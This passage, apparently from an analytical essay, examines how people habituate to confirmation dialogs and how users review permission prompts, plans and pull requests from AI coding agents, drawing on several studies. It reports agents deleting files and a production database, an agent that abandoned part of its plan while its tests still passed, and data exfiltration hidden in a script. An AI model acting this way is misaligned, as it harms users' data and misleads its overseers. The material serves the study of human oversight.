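| No attractor, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| No attractor, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swiping, 2014 | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| Swiping, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

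People again noticed more when they had to swipe than with the plain dialog, at every level of practice, and they again noticed less with repetition. Busse and colleagues conclude that these general effects hold, although the exact rates and times often differed from those in the earlier study. They suggest that the differences may be due to changes in who works on Mechanical Turk.

However, the table also shows that swiping didn't resist habituation in the replication. Between 1 and 20 displays, the odds of noticing fell by nearly the same factor with swiping (2.1) as with the plain dialog (2.3). Busse and colleagues don't discuss this. They could not reproduce the original statistical test of resistance from the published numbers, so they didn't report one. A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. The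 replication therefore doesn't refute the 2014 result, but it leaves much less reason to rely on it.

They also measured a median swiping time of 4.7 seconds at the twentieth display, compared with 3.9 in the earlier work, and question whether swiping is as quick as that work implied. But their participants were slower with the plain dialog too, so swiping added 2.7 seconds in both studies.

### Money as a substitute for risk

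Busse and colleagues then extended the experiment, because participants in the original had nothing to lose by clicking through. The new version had 1,236 participants, and each dialog appeared in front of an inspirational quotation. The key line named the message's signer, and the instructions told people to accept messages from the University of Bonn and refuse those from "Unknown". Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from "Unknown". Others had no bonus. Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone the full amount regardless of performance.

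The error rate was 12 percentage points lower with the small bonus and 14 points lower with the large one than with no bonus. This fits earlier evidence that people keep attending to a stimulus when they have a reason to, such as the possibility that an auditor will check their answers.

Twenty practice dialogs raised the error rate by 16 points compared with one, and swiping cancelled nearly all of that increase. This supports the 2014 finding, which the exact re-run failed to reproduce. But the groups also differed in how many of the later messages were unsafe, with about half unsafe after one practice dialog and only about 5% after twenty. People may miss a dangerous message because such messages are rare, as well as because the dialog is familiar.

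The effect of losing money is less certain. Among people who lost their bonus, those who had accumulated more beforehand tended to make safe choices slightly more often afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.13). Busse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that bad experiences sharpen attention, at least for a while. But careful people would also tend to accumulate more before their first mistake and make fewer mistakes later, even if the loss had no effect on them. The size of the first loss was not reliably related to the final bonus. To measure the effect of a loss, an experimenter would have to impose losses at random.

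Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, found 24 replications of user studies at 13 conferences and workshops between 2016 and 2025, none of them exact. They class the paper by Busse and colleagues as a conceptual replication, meaning a study of the original question in the same setting but with a different method and analysis. They count any change as a difference and give each paper a single label. This label fits the bonus experiment better than the re-run on the original software. A change in results between 2014 and the bonus experiment could therefore come from the new task. Busse and colleagues also warn against comparing their two experiments directly, because they advertised different pay.

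### Typing a resource's name before deleting it

Many cloud consoles and code-hosting sites use a form of the retyping attractor, such as making an operator type a database's name before deleting it. The experiments offer some support for this practice, since retyping did best at making people notice a changed line and kept doing so after 20 displays. But no experiment tested whether people check that they are deleting the right thing.

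An operator can copy a name from the screen without checking that it is the right one. Suppose she means to delete orders-test-2 but has opened the page for orders-prod-2. The dialog displays orders-prod-2, she copies it correctly, and the button becomes active. She avoids the mistake only if she compares that name with the one she had in mind. In the fake-publisher test, participants had Microsoft as an obvious name to compare with, but some of those who typed the imitation still couldn't identify it afterwards.

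This weakness is worse when an AI agent makes the request, because the engineer may have no particular name in mind. If the agent has picked the wrong database, she will copy its name just as easily.

Hiding the name might help. The operator would then have to type it from her own plan or from the ticket that requested the deletion, and if she was on the wrong page, the names wouldn't match. For an agent's request, the engineer could look up the name in a source that the agent didn't write. Typing the name would then require a real comparison, but it would take longer, and I know of no experiment that measured the benefit.

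Retyping could also become automatic. By the twentieth display in the 2014 experiment, people were copying a line of about fifty characters in 13 seconds, or roughly 50 words a minute, which leaves little time for anything except typing. They still noticed the change, but the line contained a running count that made it slightly different each time, so nobody could type it from memory. An operator who deletes the same test database every Friday can type its name from memory, and may come to do so as automatically as she would click a button. A fixed word such as "delete" would be even easier to learn. The researchers blocked pasting because it removes even the need to look at each letter.

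Different attractors suit different risks. In the earlier example, one request in fifty is bad and a bad one takes ten minutes to repair. After 20 displays in the 2014 study, swiping raised noticing by 34 percentage points over the plain dialog, and retyping raised it by 66. If people refuse every bad request they notice, swiping would save about 4 seconds of repair work per prompt and take 2.7 seconds, while retyping would save about 8 and take nearly 12. If the repair took an hour, swiping would save 25 seconds per prompt and retyping 47, so retyping would be the better choice. With the 2019 figures, swiping saves only as much time as it takes in the ten-minute case.

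These sums favour retyping for rare and destructive actions, where operators are also less likely to have memorised the name. To test directly whether retyping makes operators check the name, researchers could give them a list of resources to delete over several weeks and occasionally open the dialog for a similarly named resource that wasn't on the list. Some operators would copy a displayed name, others would supply the name themselves, and the rest would only press a button. If those who copied the name accepted the wrong resource as often as those who pressed a button, the typing would have slowed them down without making them check.

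## How people review repeated prompts from AI agents

Most browser users see a certificate warning no more than once a month. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer, can show a confirmation prompt every few minutes. Its users may therefore see the same dialog dozens of times a day, usually with a different command in it.

### What a coding agent asks permission for

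One example is Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions*, the agent reads and searches files without asking. By default, it needs approval to change a file or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), except for a few commands that only read, such as listing the contents of a folder.

Anthropic shows a typical prompt in a later version of the documentation. It has the title "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can choose Yes or No, approve all similar commands from then on, or hand such decisions to an automatic reviewer. Little besides the description and the command changes from one shell command to the next, so a request to erase a disk may differ from a request to run tests by only a line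 or two of text.

The number of prompts varies greatly between users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The agents took 2 million actions, about 111 per session, and more than 45 percent were shell commands. An average session therefore had roughly 50 shell commands, but fewer prompts, because some commands only read data and many users approve whole families of commands in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports users facing hundreds of prompts per session. Even 50 prompts a day would be ten times the rate in the three-week app-store experiment, where adherence fell markedly.

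### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a programmer is reading the prompts. Suppose three requests in every hundred are bad. A programmer who reads each prompt and refuses exactly the bad ones will approve 97 percent. Another who reads nothing and refuses three percent at random will also approve 97 percent, but she will stop only three percent of the bad requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. If fewer than three in a hundred are bad, which seems likely in routine programming, even a perfect reviewer would approve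 more than 97 percent.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. The rise may be because users have become less attentive or because the agent made fewer bad requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any prompts in about 20 percent of sessions. Those sessions don't count towards an approval rate.

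People who approve nearly every command still supervise the agent in other ways. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, and the developers studied by Baumann and colleagues corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns. They may have learned that results are easier to judge than commands. Reviewing results is an efficient way to catch a badly written function, but it happens too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

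### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure attention directly, an experimenter has to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

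Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, an AI model that blocks actions it judges risky. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic reviewer caught 89 percent. With this many testers, the human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

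The table also shows that the testers rarely caught what the automatic reviewer missed. They refused 15 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Some of the "clearly dangerous" commands were probably harder to recognize as dangerous than others, so both the testers and the reviewer allowed them.

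Every command in the table was dangerous, so the table doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch all 1,053. Anthropic found in tests that an earlier version of the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of real, harmless actions. The company gives no matching figure for the testers, so we don't know whether the 143 who refused had recognised the danger or simply refused more often than the others.

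### The decline during a session

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The odds of blocking one fell by a factor of about four, somewhat more than Bravo-Lillo found over 20 plain dialogs in 2014. The automatic reviewer's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise as dangerous than the earlier ones.

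Habituation would produce this decline, but so could a difference between the testers. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", and doesn't say whether its position was chosen at random. If it wasn't, the people who received the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have been unusually fast, since someone who doesn't read prompts gets through more of them in an hour. Suppose that 60 percent of testers are careful and have a 25 percent chance of catching the command, while the other 40 percent are hurried and have a 5 percent chance, however many prompts they have already seen. An early swap would reach both groups and be caught 17 percent of the time, but if only hurried testers get to 50 prompts, a late swap would be caught 5 percent of the time.

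Randomising the dangerous prompt's position within each session wouldn't fully solve this, because a tester who sees only 30 prompts can't receive the dangerous one after 50. A sound test would show everyone the same number of prompts and randomise where the dangerous one appears.

Even then, a decline could have other causes. The testers may have been tired by the fiftieth prompt, or keen to finish. They may also have reasoned that fifty safe requests in a row made the next one likely to be safe. Conspicuously changing the dialog's appearance for half of the testers, just before the dangerous command, would help separate habituation from these causes.

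Anthropic doesn't publish how many testers were in the early and late groups. Given the overall rate of 13.6 percent, the late group was at most 28 percent of the sample, or about 300 people, of whom about 15 would have caught the command. If the group was much smaller, the 5 percent figure is quite uncertain.

The decline also explains only about 4 percent of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have caught 179 instead of 143, which would have prevented about 36 of the 910 misses.

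### Why most testers missed the command early on

About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have habituated before the study began. They had surely dismissed many dialogs before, and habituation may spread between dialogs that look alike, as the score-box experiment suggested. If earlier exposure matters, people who have never used a coding agent should catch more dangerous commands than regular users. Anthropic doesn't report how much experience the testers had.

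Others may have read the command without understanding it. The announcement calls the participants professional testers, but its chart caption, reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software but doesn't write it might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully.

A browser game gives some idea of how often people miss threats even when they know to expect them. Players approve or refuse an AI agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, but 35 percent of commands that overstepped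 the agent's task, such as one to display a file of passwords for a cloud service.

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 65 percent of those who saw it approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, a log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server. Players may not have read or understood the log, and the command itself did not look suspicious.

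Poor comprehension can't easily explain a miss rate of 83 percent. If the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, the best comparison is with the obviously destructive commands in the game, which players missed 12 percent of the time. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so they may have known more than the testers. They were also on their guard, sometimes excessively, and blocked 45 percent of requests to delete a folder of build output, which a programmer can regenerate. Although 35 percent of players caught every threat, only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

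People outside the software industry can also refuse unwanted requests when the requests are common and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in everyday language.

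The group of 34 people who decided whether to approve each action approved the seven unrequested ones 40 percent of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. For example, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help. The approval rate for the other six actions was 32 percent.

| | Requests that deserved refusal | Share of those refused |
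|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| Players of the scalex.dev game | About 34% | About 67% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 39% | 60% |

These groups differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the table suggests that people catch more bad requests when they expect to find them. A real agent probably makes clearly dangerous requests less than once per session, which would make them even easier to miss. An experimenter could separate the effects of expectation and habituation by giving everyone the same number of prompts and varying the share of bad ones.

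The stakes were also low for Anthropic's testers. They had no files of their own to lose, and they might have assumed, correctly, that the study wouldn't let them destroy anything. Since people in the experiment by Busse and colleagues made fewer errors when they stood to lose a bonus, programmers protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6 percent. But those programmers have seen prompts for months, and no one is evaluating them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they must also pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters most.

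### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests at work. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve them by default. One third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate.

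The interviewees gave several reasons for approving quickly. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". This account is the closest to habituation. Another found it exhausting to read every request but still did so, which shows that tiredness doesn't always lead to inattention. A third often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Three people, including the one who had stopped caring, paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is reasonable because a mistake there could do little damage.

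Salerno and colleagues conclude that users may repeatedly approve prompts because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, not because they prefer to allow the actions. Software that learns from a user's past decisions could therefore wrongly treat hurried approvals as consent to future actions.

Most respondents said they adjust their attention to the risk. About 77 percent said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. These answers are hard to reconcile with the testers' performance. One possible explanation is that people have to read some of a request to notice that it is risky, and those who press Yes as soon as they recognise the box haven't read enough to know that they should take extra care.

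The answers also depend on the wording of the question. Only 48 percent said they read requests carefully, but 70 percent said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, and they didn't observe anyone at work. The study is good evidence that there are several causes, but it can't measure how much each contributes.

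Understanding may also decline with experience. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it, and they cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". They base this argument on earlier studies and did not measure how people answer prompts. A programmer who has let an agent write most of a project may know less about it after six months than she did at the start. She would then approve more requests that she can't judge, and in a log of clicks this would look just like habituation. Researchers could test the idea by occasionally stopping programmers at a prompt and asking them to explain what the command will do. If habituation is the only cause of the extra approvals, programmers should explain commands as well after months with the agent as they did in their first week.

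### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Code review provides a longer record of repeated approval. An agent proposes a change to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which a person can approve, comment on or send back for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 such reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over about seven months.

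Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten steps of experience, approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first step to 42.4 percent in the last. Over the same steps, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. But only about 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so and the rest didn't change.

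Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust in the agents, pressure from a growing workload, and habituation. They favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more also cut back most on comments. In their view, a reviewer whose growing trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers often comment to point out problems. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if the reviewers read every line.

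The researchers also compared these reviews with reviews of human programmers' work in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31 percent of the agents' pull requests and 38 percent of the human ones. By June, the agents' approval rate was 10 percentage points higher than the human rate. Greater leniency towards everyone wouldn't explain this change, but either habituation or trust could. The same gap would appear if the agents' code improved during those months while human code didn't.

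Yu and colleagues fitted a model to each person's reviews to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. The two are hard to separate, though, because a person's fortieth review always comes later than her tenth. They acknowledge that they lack a measure of code quality. If changes approved late in the period caused more faults than those approved early, that would be strong evidence of declining scrutiny.

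### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as erasing a home folder. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

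The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. They found that users approved the prompt automatically in 80 of these cases, and that the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision in 31. Some cases had both problems.

The automatic approvals came from users who had switched on what programmers call "YOLO mode", which lets an agent act without asking, so these users had no prompts to overlook. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, though some may have wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Annoyance is also different from habituation, because people who turn prompts off out of irritation must still be noticing them.

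In the 31 cases of uninformative approval, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, though it looks like a routine installation step. In another case, the OpenAI coding agent Codex needed to replace one word in a file and asked the user to approve a dense line of script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. A user who saw such a prompt for the first time and read every character could still approve something harmful, so restoring users' attention wouldn't help unless the prompt also showed which files would change.

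The classification has no category for a clear prompt that someone approved without reading, which is the failure that habituation would cause. Users who made that mistake might not realise it or might not want to describe it in public. The counts therefore can't show how often habituation led to damage. They also don't give a failure rate for human review, because a user who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

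## Asking for approval less often

Changing a prompt's colour or making people retype a name may keep them reading a prompt they have seen many times. The alternative is to show it less often. The model fitted to the app-store experiment gives a rough idea of the gain. It predicts that if someone sees ten fixed warnings a day, her adherence will fall from 89 to 68 percent after a working week, when she has seen 50. If she sees two a day, she will have seen ten by then, and her predicted adherence is 86 percent.

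Two prompts a day add up to 50 after five working weeks, so asking less often only postpones the decline in attention unless attention recovers between prompts. It does recover at least partly, since people in the five-day scanner experiment regained roughly half of each day's loss overnight. Longer gaps should help more, although Davis's results with rats suggest that any habituation that still develops with wide spacing may last longer.

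Removing harmless prompts also makes the remaining ones more worth reading. In the earlier example, one request in fifty was bad, and reading each request took 20 seconds and saved an average of 12. If the agent stops asking about 40 of the 49 harmless requests, one in ten of the remaining requests is bad. Reading each one still takes 20 seconds but now saves an average of 60. People might therefore read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, even if habituation was never the problem.

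A system that asks for approval less often needs another way to handle the mistakes that the missing prompts might have caught. It can let users undo mistakes, or it can rely on an approved plan, a standing rule or an automatic reviewer. Each of these options leaves a different risk.

### Undo and confinement

A confirmation prompt prevents a mistake only if the user recognises it in advance, whereas undo lets them correct it once they can see what happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log of the agent's actions with an Undo button for each reversible one, along with regular snapshots of files and documents.

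*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversible action as one that a second action can exactly cancel, or exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id. Here exec(a) is the effect of action a, a⁻¹ is the action that undoes it, and id means no overall change. Renaming a file usually meets this definition. Restarting an application doesn't, because the downtime can't be undone. Restoring a deleted database from last night's snapshot doesn't either, because any orders placed since then are lost.

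In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, a version-control system, a database and three web browsers. Success depended on what the system had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery method they used. They also sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the labels supplied with the tool implied a different class from the one Waghmare and Sufi assigned. An agent that relied on the supplied labels might therefore skip a necessary prompt or show an unnecessary one. Their classes are also uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched theirs. But asking only where undo is doubtful need not mean many prompts, as a guard that used the classes added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs.

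Few current agents can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it in time. An engineer who has stopped reading prompts may not read the action log either, and may discover a deletion only after the snapshot has expired. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. People would probably habituate to a frequent countdown too, but missing one would do little harm if they could still undo the action.

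Running a program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from most of the computer, limits the damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox in which the company's coding agent can read files and change those in its workspace but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, so someone who used to see 50 prompts a day would see about eight. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

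Some of the remaining prompts are requests to run a command outside the sandbox, so an inattentive click can remove the protection. According to Anthropic's *sandbox environments*, even a sandboxed agent can leak any data it can read if it has network access, and can alter the project's code if it has write access. The practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they relaxed in isolated environments were right to do so only if they knew what the isolation covered.

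### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can also describe everything it intends to do and ask for approval once. This removes the prompts for individual steps and may give the user better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action itself may not contain the information people need to judge it. For example, copying customer records to a folder and making that folder public can each look harmless, while a plan that lists both looks alarming. Experienced users also seem to prefer fewer, larger decisions. Of 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

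Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but the gap could arise even if users reviewed both with equal care, because a plan contains many decisions. If each step independently had a 3 percent chance of prompting a rejection, users would reject 39 percent of 16-step plans.

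Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user found something wrong with it, either. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. A user who likes the plan but wants one more test will press it.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) examined what people ask for when they review plans. Sixteen participants, mostly developers and students, planned two new features for a bookmark manager. They planned one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and the other with Waypoint, a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets users comment on specific parts. In the ordinary mode, they intervened 54 times. Only 20 of those interventions concerned the software's behaviour, how to build it or how to test it. Fourteen asked for clarification or more detail, 12 asked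 for a different presentation, and eight steered the session. If Claude Code's users behave similarly, many of their rejections are requests for a clearer document.

The rate also varies between products. Felder and colleagues cite another coding agent whose users approved 82 percent of its plans. People skim plans too. Of ten practitioners the researchers interviewed beforehand, six described reading only part of a plan, limiting their time on it or letting it through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Habituation may therefore affect how people review plans, though more slowly because plans appear less often and differ more from each other.

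Presenting the plan more clearly with Waypoint changed what people looked at. Interventions about behaviour or tests rose from 13 to 35, and average review time rose from 8 to 18 minutes. Participants also became more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. A clearer plan may therefore raise confidence more than understanding, although such a short quiz with only 16 participants could easily have missed a modest improvement.

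*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar problem in an experiment in which 248 people supervised an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution didn't help people judge when to trust the result, possibly because plausible plans misled them. Their involvement improved some flawed plans but made others worse.

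The main remaining risk is that the agent departs from the approved plan. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the agents kept to the changes that participants had requested. With ordinary plans, the agents followed 11 of the 18 requests that the researchers could assess, compared with 31 of 33 with Waypoint. One agent stopped after the server-side work and never made the planned changes to the website and mobile app, yet its code passed every test of the required behaviour. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan also turns on automatic review for later steps, so a user who skims the plan may get no further routine prompts.

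### Standing rules

A standing rule lets a user decide a whole class of requests in advance. Yan also tested such rules in the experiment with 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant. One group approved each action. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions that fitted no category ran automatically. For a third group, an AI model had already decided which actions needed the participant's approval and which could run without it.

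| | Approved each action | Wrote own rules | Had a model screen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| All unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 129 s | 120 s |

The rules cut prompts by about 40 percent, but after adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked a smaller share than the model's screening did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved could be due to chance.

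Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. "Ask" is an understandable choice for someone who can't foresee the requests, but participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant received a prompt for an action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it.

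These results count against the idea that people judge prompts better when they see fewer. The rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people asked to approve every action, and a larger share of those prompts deserved refusal (about 52 percent compared with 39), yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. Selection explains part of this, because people who strongly opposed an action could block it with a "never" rule and never see the prompt. But it can't explain all of it, since the rule writers still blocked less when all actions are counted, including those stopped automatically. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

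The experiment took about 11 minutes, however, so it provides little evidence about attention over weeks. Some of the approvals were also harmless, such as those for the call to the airport. Yan recruited more than half of the rule writers later to even out the groups, so allocation was only partly random. The result was similar in the original random sample.

Programmers have often gone further than Yan's participants. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

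Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This includes users who may have silenced prompts for only one harmless command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed altogether, which is a clearer sign that users are opting out of them.

Standing rules are especially risky when people are already habituated, because someone who clicks "don't ask again" without reading a bad request also approves similar requests in future. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that such clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. They attribute the deletion of a production database by the coding agent Replit in July 2025 to a configuration that gave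 it write access to live systems during development work. Rules that cover one exact command and expire after a few weeks would reduce this danger but lead to more prompts.

People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether their rules work. Yan's participants felt equally in control in all three groups, although some groups were better protected than others. Conversely, developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had little control over an agent even after setting limits in advance.

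### An automatic reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic reviewer described earlier replaces most prompts. File reads and edits within the project normally go ahead without review, partly because users can inspect the edits later through version control. Most other actions, including many shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer alternative. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

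Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes automatic review once the user approves the action in question. These limits bring in a person when the agent keeps attempting risky actions or the reviewer keeps stopping legitimate work. Isolated errors should rarely trigger them. At the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for an earlier version, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 wrong blocks.

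Errors can cluster, though. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. In that case, most fallback prompts will concern legitimate actions, and users may learn to approve them all. Habituation should develop slowly because these prompts are rare, but a user who approves one without reading it overrides a reviewer that has just blocked actions several times.

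In Yan's third group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight harmless ones run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants should have refused those seven, but they approved 46 percent of them. Claude Code avoids handing decisions back this way by blocking first and asking the user only after repeated blocks, although it sometimes stops something the user wanted.

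Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

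These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each approach had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the approaches were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in total.

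Users also chose their own mode, and those doing sensitive work had a reason to choose manual approval. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have offered more opportunities to damage a live database. Some manual sessions may also have involved little approval, since broad standing rules let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from reviewing commands that nobody had been reviewing. However, longer unattended sessions give an agent more chances to cause harm, which would make automatic review look worse in the comparison. The comparison fits the results with 1,053 testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic reviewer did. But only a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted harm in all their sessions could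 show how much damage automatic review prevents.

Automatic reviewers also miss some dangerous actions. The user may then be the only check, but without prompts she has to notice the problem by watching the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them are watching. Watching is harder with several agents at once. One engineer told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to.

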